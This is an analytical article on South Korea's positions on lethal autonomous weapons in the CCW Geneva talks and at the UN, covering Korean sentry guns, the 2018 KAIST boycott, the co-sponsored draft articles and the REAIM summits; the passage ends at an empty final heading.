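# South Korea's position on lethal autonomous weapons at the CCW and the United Nations

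## The Geneva talks and South Korea's stake in them

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States dispute the exact definition. Since 2014 they have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need their own rules, and South Korea (officially the Republic of Korea) has taken part from the first meeting. It makes advanced weapons, faces North Korea's army across a fortified border, and relies on a military alliance with the United States. Its diplomats have made statements in Geneva, voted on resolutions at the UN General Assembly in New York, and hosted a summit on military AI. Whether these actions show a change of position depends partly on what supporting or opposing a proposal commits a state to in each forum.

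The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that is half drone and half missile, is an example of the weapons the talks are about. Its operators choose an area in advance, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The Harpy flies there, switches on a seeker that picks up radar signals, finds an air-defence radar and dives into it without anyone approving that particular target. With most guided missiles, a person assigns the target. SIPRI found only four weapons of the Harpy's general type in service that could find, track and attack targets on their own, all of them Israeli. South Korea bought 100 Harpys in 1997, according to *Killer Robots and South Korea*, a factsheet by the peace campaign Korea Peace Now.

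### How Geneva and New York decide

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties in 2026. The convention sets out how states join and how they can add new rules. The prohibitions are in five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, a state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. Many states decline at least one. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that 126 states had joined the convention by July 2023 but only 109 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would likewise bind only the states that accepted it.

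Any party may propose a new protocol, but the parties adopt protocols by consensus, so in practice each party has a veto, over procedure as well as substance. In 2023 the parties could not even confirm their rules of procedure, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, written by disarmament campaigners, blamed consensus for the lack of progress. Defenders of the rule reply that it keeps the main military powers in the talks, and that a treaty without them would restrain few of the weapons that matter.

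The LAWS talks began as informal meetings of experts in 2014. At the end of 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference (the parties hold one every five years) replaced them with a Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The group is open to every party, which makes it more a standing negotiation among government delegations than a panel of specialists. It first met in November 2017. In 2018 and 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, which reaffirm that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The word "instrument" is deliberately open and could mean a treaty or a non-binding text. The group agreed on a set of elements in September 2026, two months before the Review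 Conference that had to decide what to do with it.

In the General Assembly, by contrast, each of the UN's 193 members has one vote, a resolution passes by majority, and no single state can block it. Draft resolutions on weapons go to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. These resolutions are recommendations, so a government can vote for one that calls for progress towards a treaty and still oppose the treaty in Geneva. It can also attach an explanation of vote saying what its vote does not commit it to.

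### The options before states

States have broadly four options. The most far-reaching is a pre-emptive ban, which would prohibit fully autonomous weapons before they come into wide use. CCW parties set a precedent in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. By April 2018, 22 states supported such a ban on autonomous weapons. The second option, a two-tier approach, would prohibit only autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the others, for example by limiting where they operate, for how long and against what. The third is a non-binding text, such as a political declaration or a code of good practice. Finally, states can decide that existing law is enough. IHL already obliges commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use.

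A ban on every weapon that chooses its own targets would outlaw the Harpy. A two-tier treaty might well allow it, since it hunts radars and not people, but would limit its search area and flying time. Under a non-binding text, its owner would promise to use it responsibly, and under existing law alone nothing would change. A state that says it supports "rules" on autonomous weapons has therefore said little until it specifies which rules and whether they would be binding. By October 2026, a tracker of state positions listed 130 countries in favour of a treaty. Løvold (2026) cited this figure in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* and predicted that the United States and Russia would hold out for voluntary measures.

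### What South Korea has at stake

South Korea's stake in the talks starts with its border. The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the buffer strip between the two Koreas, is about 250 kilometres long, and Seoul lies only 35 miles to its south. South Korea has traditionally guarded it with large numbers of young conscripts, but fewer are available. The active-duty force fell from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for the US military. The number of eligible conscripts also fell, from 455,551 in 2016 to 322,674 in 2025, according to UNDEF's *Corea del Sur impulsa la integración de sistemas de uso militar*, an Argentine defence university's reprint of an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London.

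The alliance with the United States also pushes South Korea towards more autonomy in its weapons. In a joint communiqué quoted by Korea Peace Now, the two governments committed to finding "new and innovative means of countering the North Korean threat", including robotics and autonomous technologies. South Korea is also preparing to take over wartime command of its own forces from the United States, with a target date of 2028. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) lists that transfer among the reasons for the military's rapid adoption of AI, along with the shortage of conscripts and the North's nuclear and missile programmes.

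South Korea's arms industry also gives it a stake in the talks. Based on figures in *South Korea as a Rising Defence Exporter* (Lee 2025), the value of contracts that NATO's European members awarded to South Korean firms roughly tripled between 2018–21 and the period beginning with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Hanwha and its competitors now advertise AI and drones prominently.

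A broad ban would therefore harm South Korea's interests, but this does not show that those interests determined what its diplomats said. Choi explains why the army buys AI, not why the foreign ministry takes a particular position in Geneva.

### The SGR-A1 sentry gun

Much of South Korea's reputation in this debate goes back to the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for border defence in the 2000s. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes how its cameras, heat sensors and pattern-recognition software can pick out a person up to two miles away by day. The SGR-A1 can also call out a warning, recognise raised hands as surrender, and fire a light machine gun at targets up to 800 metres away.

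The dispute is over who decides to fire. Specialists say a human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, "on the loop" if the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if nobody supervises the weapon in real time.

Samsung said publicly that the SGR-A1 kept a human in the loop. In 2007 it said that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesperson said that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Velez-Green, then at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, thought they probably could. He cited several outside reports, including one written for the US Office of Naval Research, and a remark by the leader of Samsung's team that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". He took "should" to imply that the robot could make the decision. The word is weak evidence,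 and Velez-Green conceded that the conflicting reports left the matter open, but he added that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an autonomous mode after the gun's bad press.

Later accounts from sources with less at stake lean towards Samsung's version. SIPRI reported in 2017 that the gun could only alert an operator, who then took control, and that each unit needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and had no reason to play the gun down, called it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon and said it fires "if a human grants the command". Soldiers most likely used it with a human in the loop, but it is still unknown whether the software also contained an autonomous mode.

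Sources also disagree about where the robot was stationed. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) reported that a defence ministry spokesman had confirmed in July 2010 that the military was testing such robots along the border. It also cited South Korea's Yonhap news agency as saying that one unit stood at a guard post inside the DMZ. SIPRI wrote that the gun never entered the zone, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, and that the army had retired it by 2017 after trials in places including Iraq and Afghanistan. The border trials are well attested, but the exact location remains uncertain because the armistice could have been violated.

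There is less doubt about what a second Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, could do. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to carry out every step of an attack by itself. SIPRI found that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added modes with a human in or on the loop and kept the fully autonomous one. In the most restrictive mode, an operator must type a password before the gun can fire. Human control therefore depends on which mode the customer chooses. DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen the most restrictive one, and its statement is the main evidence of their choice.

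Velez-Green also used the SGR-A1 to argue against a universal ban. He reasoned that a gun that fires without human permission could stop waves of attackers who would overwhelm human operators, and so would deter the North from attacking. He thought the usual objection, that sensors cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, had little force in the DMZ, where anyone within range is presumably a combatant. But people occasionally flee south across the zone, and their only protection from a gun that treats everyone as an enemy would be its surrender-recognition software. His essay makes the strategic case that a South Korean official could make against a ban, but it is not evidence that any official did.

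### The KAIST boycott

In 2018 the argument shifted from guns to KAIST, South Korea's leading research university. On 20 February KAIST opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Hanwha's parent group had bought Samsung Techwin, the maker of the SGR-A1, three years earlier. The centre's announced projects included AI-based command and decision systems and software for tracking and recognising objects. Korean media also reported work on armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines. Hanwha Systems' chief executive spoke of combining AI with existing "weapons systems", according to The Korea Times (2018), whereas KAIST described the company as an "IT firm".

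The first protest came on 5 March, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wrote to Foreign Minister Kang Kyung-wha. It asked her to explain the centre's purpose at the next GGE session in April and to adopt national law against fully autonomous weapons.

Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) announced a boycott of KAIST in *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research until its president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The signatories were more than fifty researchers from 30 countries and territories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

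Within days, KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, denied that the university intended to develop lethal autonomous weapons or "killer robots". He promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018), the researchers called off the boycott on 9 April. The GGE met in Geneva the same week.

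KAIST gave the researchers the assurance they had asked for, nearly in their own words, but neither side had spelled out what meaningful human control would require. A target-recognition system that leaves the final decision to a soldier would not obviously break the promise. The researchers had not asked KAIST to close the centre or stop working with Hanwha, and the university's promise placed no limit on Hanwha or the defence ministry.

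### Programmes and rules in 2025 and 2026

The ministry's plans have since expanded beyond the single sentry gun. In spring 2026 it announced that it would cut the troops at guard posts near the DMZ from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of them with AI-enabled surveillance. Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said that keeping long lines of soldiers along the fence was "physically impossible". Choi notes that the 22nd Infantry Division, a front-line unit, already uses AI to analyse surveillance footage. Software that only watches a fence is not an autonomous weapon, but the analysis that UNDEF reprinted describes a planned network that would link the surveillance sensors to drones and legged "combat robots". Detecting an intruder would then be much closer to attacking one.

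Hanwha's Loitering Precision Guided Weapon comes closer to the weapons under discussion in Geneva. Choi gives 2029 as the target year for its development and describes it as using AI in flight to detect targets and launch attack drones. Whether it would count as a LAWS depends on whether a person must approve the strike, a detail missing from Choi's description.

Public rules on that point have lagged behind the hardware. The ministry set up a high-level Defense Data and AI Committee in 2024 and an AI planning bureau in January 2026, but it is not clear that it has published any rule on human control over autonomous weapons. A November 2025 conference paper, reprinted by In Compliance Magazine, described the country's ethical framework for defence AI as still under development. The AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law, excludes defence, and to fill that gap 33 lawmakers from the ruling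 party and the largest opposition party submitted a defence AI bill on 27 January 2026, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026).

The closest South Korea has come to an official standard is a statement of principle in its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI. It wrote that "appropriate human involvement" must be maintained, including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force, and that responsibility can never pass to a machine. The submission expressly excludes LAWS and does not specify who must approve an attack or at what stage.

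## From the first statements to joint draft articles, 2014 to 2023

South Korea first spoke about autonomous weapons at the CCW on 14 November 2013, when it supported the proposal to open talks. It gave its first detailed statement on 13 May 2014, the opening day of the first meeting of experts. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, summarises what each government said that week.

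By Wareham's account, the South Korean delegate wanted an "objective review of relevant technology" and a "common understanding on terminology". The delegate accepted that weapons were becoming more autonomous and might pose "challenges" to IHL, but warned that the talks should not restrict robots for peaceful purposes, though the examples given were robots that protect soldiers and clear explosives. South Korea was also drafting an "ethics charter" for people who develop, make and use robots. Wareham recorded no South Korean view on a ban, which five states called for at the meeting: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. She grouped South Korea with countries such as India, Italy and the United Kingdom, whose statements gave no national position.

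South Korea was clearer about human control a year later, when it said on 13 April 2015 that it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control". It feared that such weapons would malfunction and that nobody would be accountable for what they did, and it found them ethically troubling. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries' positions, quotes this passage from the official text. The statement also returned to civilian robots, saying South Korea was determined to expand their "peaceful applications". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reminded the foreign minister of this in 2018.

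The campaigners had similar worries. In *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), the campaign argued that requiring meaningful human control was equivalent to banning weapons without it. South Korea did not draw that conclusion. Wareham listed four states that said they had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom), and South Korea was not among them. It was one of eight countries whose ambassadors helped the chair run the meeting's thematic sessions.

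### "Premature"

South Korea attended every CCW meeting on the subject from 2014 to 2019. In March 2018, during the KAIST dispute, the campaign asked Seoul to work towards a legally binding instrument. On 13 April, in its best-known statement on the subject, South Korea told the GGE that negotiating one was "premature". It asked for more meetings "to enhance our common understanding", without prejudging what policy should follow.

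At the same session, Austria and other governments proposed that the CCW agree in November to start negotiating a treaty, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported. A group of African states wanted a treaty "at the earliest", and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, also called for a binding text.

South Korea called it "premature" to negotiate any binding instrument, which ruled out both a ban and milder treaties for the time being but left open what it might accept later. "Opposed a ban" would be an outsider's summary, and Human Rights Watch did not use it in its entry on South Korea. Human Rights Watch wrote in its survey that the Netherlands "rejected" calls for a ban and that Russia "consistently opposed" a binding instrument, but for South Korea it reported only the 2018 statement. Korea Peace Now likewise noted only that South Korea was not among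 the 30 countries that had endorsed a ban by May 2020.

In 2019 South Korea softened its tone a little. It acknowledged the need for "a concerted response" to potentially grave challenges and committed to helping develop "realistic international norms" in the long term. This wording did not commit it to a treaty or a date. That March it also said that it had no lethal autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop or acquire them. Human Rights Watch's source for this assurance is a Twitter post by the campaign, so the exact wording is less certain than that of the 2015 statement. How much the assurance ruled out would also depend on the definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which states had not agreed on.

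The eleven guiding principles that the GGE completed in 2019 covered several South Korean concerns. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, and the CCW is an appropriate forum. The parties adopted the principles by consensus, so South Korea accepted them, as did governments that wanted a treaty.

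The next two years produced little. The pandemic disrupted the 2020 meetings. That December, South Korea's foreign ministry and the UN held their annual disarmament conference, where officials, experts and industry representatives called for international norms to prevent arms races, according to Lim in *Korea-UN Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Meeting*. Their call did not commit Seoul to anything.

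South Korea spoke on IHL, the characteristics of the weapons, the human role and military uses of the technology during the GGE's three meetings in 2021, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. That document lists the speakers in order but doesn't record what they said. The group then failed to agree on a substantive report, and SIPRI largely blamed Russia and a handful of other states, particularly India and Cuba. The Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 therefore had little to build on.

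The conference's declaration affirmed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, and that humans remain accountable for decisions on the use of force. South Korea repeated both points the next year in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a paper it proposed with Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

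### The case for waiting and the replies

South Korea's most consistent argument was that states had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A loose definition could extend a ban to weapons that armies already owned, such as South Korea's Harpys, while a narrow one could miss the weapons people feared. Spain made the same point in 2014, saying it would be premature to propose even a moratorium until states had defined its scope.

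South Korea also wanted to protect civilian robotics. Software that recognises a person can guide a rescue robot or aim a gun, so a ban on developing autonomous weapons might also restrict civilian research. The Netherlands called a ban "unfeasible" in 2016, mainly because most AI technology comes from civilian work.

South Korea adopted the argument that existing law is enough only after 2014. That year it mentioned "challenges" to IHL, while Canada called the law sufficient for the time being. The joint papers of 2022 and 2023 relied on IHL throughout. If a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, using it is already illegal, and commanders already answer for the attacks they order. A new treaty might add little, and an early ban could forbid weapons that would have spared civilians. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, told the 2014 meeting that robots might eventually behave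 more ethically in war than soldiers do. He thought a ban premature but supported a moratorium until states agreed on definitions.

Supporters of a treaty had replies to all of this. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who later signed the KAIST letter, told the 2015 meeting that defining autonomy was "straight-forward". He thought it should be possible to examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether it allowed meaningful human control. Argentina suggested concentrating on human control because definitions were so difficult. Human control is a reasonable basis for a rule, but Russell was probably too optimistic about checking it. Outside experts could not agree on whether the SGR-A1 sentry gun could fire by itself, and a software update could change the answer for any such weapon.

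Treaty supporters cited the ban on blinding lasers more than any other precedent. It outlawed one weapon but still allowed people to make lasers for surgery and industry, which suggests that a ban need not cripple a civilian technology. The Czech Republic objected that autonomous weapons were "nothing like blinding lasers", because states did not yet know what they wanted to limit.

Treaty supporters also doubted that IHL was enough. States are supposed to check new weapons for legality, but Pakistan pointed out that each state does so alone. Norway feared that "no one" might be responsible when humans played so small a role. Several governments cited the Martens Clause, a provision of IHL that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Human Rights Watch (2018) began its remarks to the April 2018 session with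 the KAIST boycott and a protest by thousands of Google employees against a US military AI project, both of which were at least some evidence of what the public conscience might be.

Timing was harder to compromise on. Egypt argued in 2014 that experience showed it was best to ban weapons beforehand. A state that waits until the technology is well understood has given up on a pre-emptive ban, even if it accepts a treaty later. South Korea's concern about definitions was a good reason to draft carefully but a weaker reason not to start, because negotiators could have worked out the definition as they went. Even if South Korea had supported negotiations, they would probably not have produced a treaty, because the United States and Russia also called them "premature" in 2019 and either could block them.

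### The draft articles

The 2022 principles were voluntary. The parties would declare that they "intend to" apply them "as appropriate", and could share their experience if they wished. In March 2023 the same six states turned much of the content into *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which looked more like a treaty. Poland had joined them by the next revision, according to a UNODA document list. In 2025 the sponsors, still including South Korea, submitted draft articles again with more European support, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

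The draft included a working definition of LAWS, which South Korea had been asking for since 2014. The definition is close to the usual description and covers weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by themselves. The sponsors adopted it only for the draft, so it did not bind them elsewhere.

Article 1 prohibits states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians or spread terror among them, and from designing ones whose attacks would invariably cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. It also bars autonomous weapons from carrying out attacks for which their commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop other autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control their effects as IHL requires.

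To achieve that, developers should test the weapon rigorously and lawyers should review it. Developers should also consider limits on the types of target it can attack and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. Other suggestions are a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or deactivate itself, and steps to reduce "automation bias", the tendency of operators to trust a machine's output too readily.

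Articles 2 to 5 cover the use of autonomous weapons. Commanders may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions if they do so in good faith and with due diligence. They must intend to strike military objectives, must not attack if they expect excessive civilian harm, and must assess which precautions are feasible. Under Article 5, they may also need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution where it could reduce the danger to civilians. Article 6 covers human responsibility, including a responsible chain of command, training, understandable controls, and the reporting and investigation of possible violations.

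The draft's prohibitions add no new law because IHL already forbids what they are meant to prevent, such as attacks on civilians with any weapon. Article 1 applies that rule at the design stage, when engineers can still act on it. Most of the practical safeguards, such as testing and time limits, are worded with "should" or "may", so states can choose whether to adopt them. Under Article 7, the articles neither create legal obligations nor permit departures from existing ones. The draft is structured like a two-tier treaty, but a state that ignored it would break the law only where IHL already bound it.

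A list of precautions gives a commander more guidance than the word "proportionality", and states that would refuse a treaty might still follow the list. Human Rights Watch had already made the main objection to non-binding measures in 2020, arguing that they are useful but cannot replace a treaty that sets explicit limits and resolves disagreements about human control.

### A sentry gun under the draft

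The draft's definition of an autonomous weapon covers a gun that an army sets to fire at anyone who enters a closed border strip, with no soldier approving the shots. It would not cover a gun that cannot fire until an operator approves the shot, which is how Samsung described the SGR-A1.

Article 1 would probably not prohibit the gun. Its designers intend it to stop enemy soldiers, and it could be used lawfully in a strip that civilians never enter. They should still test it at night and in fog, and on people with their hands raised. A legal review should consider whether its use can comply with the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The designers might also limit its range and angle of fire, and make it switch off after a set time.

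The commander then has to justify turning the gun on. Article 3 allows an army to use an autonomous weapon to keep the enemy out of a specific location that is itself a military objective, if the weapon can reliably keep its fire within that location. A border gun fits this well. But if refugees sometimes cross the strip, the commander must take them into account and keep the gun off if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Feasible precautions might include a loudspeaker warning, a soldier watching the screen, or switching the gun off when people tend to cross. If the gun kills a refugee, the army should investigate and, where appropriate, hold someone accountable. The articles have no specific rule on surrender, although IHL already forbids attacks on people who have surrendered.

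An army that took all these steps could use the gun without a person approving any shot. Campaigners would surely argue that a gun like this lacks meaningful human control, and if it does, their ban would outlaw it.

In May 2014 South Korea asked what the terms meant and offered no list of unacceptable weapons. By 2023 it was co-sponsoring a definition, a set of design prohibitions and detailed guidance for commanders. It had not moved towards accepting new legal obligations. It called treaty negotiations premature in 2018, and Article 7 of the 2023 draft ruled out any new duty. The draft was also weaker on human control than South Korea's own 2015 statement. The phrase "meaningful human control" appears in neither the 2022 principles nor the seven draft articles. The United States had objected in 2014 that the phrase did not capture the full range of human involvement in developing and using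 a weapon. South Korea may therefore have accepted the omission to secure a joint text with the United States, so the omission is weak evidence that it had changed its mind.

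## Voluntary rules for military AI, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, a month before it co-sponsored the draft articles in Geneva, South Korea co-hosted a summit in The Hague on all military uses of AI, including weapons, intelligence analysis, logistics and advice to commanders. It has since led much of the diplomacy on this subject, hosting the next summit, sponsoring three UN resolutions with the Netherlands and chairing a Security Council debate. None of the resulting texts is legally binding, and the UN resolutions largely leave autonomous weapons to the talks in Geneva.

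### The US declaration

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it agree that they should review the legality of military AI and have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, including weapons. The declaration also says they should train operators to understand a system's limits, test each system for its specific intended uses, and be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly.

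The declaration covers autonomous weapons but bans none of them, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. An army could follow it and still let a sentry gun fire by itself. The same is true of the draft articles in Geneva, but they did list weapons that states should not design.

South Korea had endorsed the declaration by early 2024. The endorsement committed it politically to apply the measures, say publicly that it was doing so, and encourage other states to join. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspection system.

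### From The Hague to Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), with South Korea as co-host. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" for responsible use and further discussion. The hosts did not invite Russia.

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, together with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, was more specific. Endorsing governments accepted that IHL applies to military AI, that people remain responsible for its effects, and that states must maintain "appropriate human involvement", including in the use of force. They also agreed to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had included a nearly identical nuclear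 clause in the first version of its declaration but dropped it from the November 2023 revision.

About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document. In its 2025 submission to the UN, the Republic of Korea repeated the Blueprint's clauses on human involvement and nuclear weapons almost word for word. The nuclear clause is firmer because it identifies the decisions that humans must control.

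The third summit, which South Korea again co-hosted, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, not in September 2025, the date given in South Korea's submission. *Pathways to Action*, the outcome document of REAIM (2026), opens with the potential benefits of military AI, such as less danger for soldiers and better protection for civilians, then turns to the risks and the need for "enhanced shared understandings" of them. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the document at the summit, including South Korea but not the United States or China.

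REAIM had therefore lost the support of both leading AI powers within three years. For a voluntary text, this matters more than a low number of endorsements, because the usual argument for making a text voluntary is that the major powers will then take part.

### The resolution with the Netherlands

South Korea and the Netherlands took the subject of military AI to the UN General Assembly in autumn 2024. The Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) described the result as the first UN resolution on the topic. In the text, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), the Assembly affirmed that international law, including IHL and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It also stressed the importance of "responsible application".

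The First Committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). The full Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 79/239, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted for it and Russia against.

The resolution also led to a report by the UN Secretary-General, for which states submitted views "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The New York discussion therefore covers software that recommends a target to an officer, while the Geneva discussion covers weapons that use similar software to attack by themselves. This division kept the new process from competing directly with the GGE. It also meant that supporters and opponents of a LAWS treaty could both vote for the resolution, so South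 Korea's sponsorship is weak evidence of its views on such a treaty.

In 2025 the sponsors proposed another resolution, which added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. Lee (2025) counted 64 co-sponsors in *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*. The UN secretariat put the extra cost of the meeting at about $78,000. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

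The American vote was the main change from the previous year. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution provided for three days of talks and a factual summary, so the warning must have been about where such talks might lead. The United States also said it welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN, but three months later it declined to endorse the REAIM text, a non-UN document.

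South Korea had sponsored a resolution that its main ally, the United States, opposed. This is some evidence that South Korea does not simply follow the United States on military AI, but the disagreement arose because the United States voted against a policy it had supported a year earlier, while South Korea continued to support it.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchanges of 15–17 June 2026 as the first of their kind under UN auspices. Participants discussed targeting systems such as Maven, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected anything binding, and the United States did not attend. Most participants agreed only that further consultations would be useful. The South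 Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the next few months considering what the General Assembly might do next.

That autumn, South Korea and the Netherlands proposed a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The First Committee approved their third resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, according to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, on a South Korean government website. Support in the committee grew slightly each year, from 165 votes in 2024 to 166 in 2025 and 171 in 2026.

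### South Korea's reasoning

South Korea explained its views on military AI most fully in the 2025 submission. It argued that AI could help commanders tell combatants from civilians and estimate the damage an attack would do. It said AI could also help monitor ceasefires and check compliance with arms control agreements, and mentioned a pilot project to make its peacekeepers' camp in South Sudan safer. The risks it listed included systems whose output nobody can explain, biased data, and operators who rely too heavily on machines.

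It concluded from this that governance should be flexible and support innovation. It warned against "overly risk-centric or restrictive" discussion and called it "premature" to establish legally binding instruments without a shared understanding of what responsible military AI is. It said discussions should be "realistic and proceed incrementally".

South Korea had used the same word, "premature", about a LAWS treaty in 2018. The 2025 remark concerned other military AI, so it does not show that South Korea still held that view of autonomous weapons. Still, both remarks rest on similar reasoning, that states should agree on what they are talking about before they consider obligations.

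Sangjin Kim, South Korea's deputy ambassador to the UN, offered a broader justification that April. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Sangjin KIM*, Kim (2025) told the UN Disarmament Commission that emerging technologies are "inherently value-neutral" and that their effects depend on how people use them. On this view, rules should mainly govern how people use a technology. The argument works well for an image classifier, which can find a wounded civilian or a target, but less well for a weapon designed to attack civilians. South Korea's own draft articles in Geneva would prohibit states from designing such a weapon.

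On 24 September 2025, during South Korea's presidency of the Security Council, President Lee Jae Myung chaired a Council debate on AI and international peace and security. About 80 states and observers took part. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" (Klare, 2025). At the debate, Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof announced a report that the Global Commission on REAIM had worked on for 18 months, according to HCSS (2025), the Dutch research institute that serves as the commission's secretariat.

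Six weeks later Kim told the First Committee that the debate had shown broad interest among states and that it was "crucial to maintain this momentum". The goal in *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5* (Kim, 2025) is for states to "unite to establish principles" for the responsible use of AI. Kim presented the informal exchanges as part of a step-by-step process but did not say whether it would end in a treaty. The Dutch representative was more explicit at the same meeting: "We do not presume a fixed endpoint".

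### Russia's objection to "responsible use"

Russia told the First Committee in November 2025 that the resolution promoted "an exclusively Western approach" to military AI. *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025) records its reasons. The sponsors had based the text on responsible use, by which they meant AI that is human-centred, reliable and trustworthy. Russia said that these criteria were not in IHL and that states had not agreed on them. It also objected that the text endorsed REAIM, which it considered insufficiently inclusive, and exaggerated the risks of a technology that could reduce errors in combat. It thought the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost.

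Russia's objection to the word "responsible" had some merit, because the word is not one of the tests IHL applies to an attack. Russia also had some reason to call REAIM exclusive, since the organisers had not invited it to The Hague. The phrase "exclusively Western" is harder to defend, because Kenya and Singapore co-hosted the Seoul summit, Egypt belonged to the core group that worked on the resolution, and the committee voted 148 to 2, with 7 abstentions, to keep a paragraph on responsible application.

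Those votes do not show that states agree on what "responsible" means, and Russia was not the only state to object. Mexico voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on some paragraphs, objecting that the sponsors had decided the term's meaning in advance and had given weight to talks among small groups of like-minded countries. Iran, which abstained on the whole text, called the term ambiguous.

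Mexico and Egypt wanted a stricter text, while Russia wanted less emphasis on risk. Mexico criticised the sponsors for resisting clear references to human control. Egypt voted for every paragraph but said that the resolution should not mention human control in a "thinned out manner" or treat the opportunities of military AI as equal to its dangers. If South Korea and the Netherlands strengthened the language on human control to satisfy Mexico and Egypt, they would probably lose the support of some governments that the milder wording had attracted.

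### Do voluntary norms help or delay a treaty?

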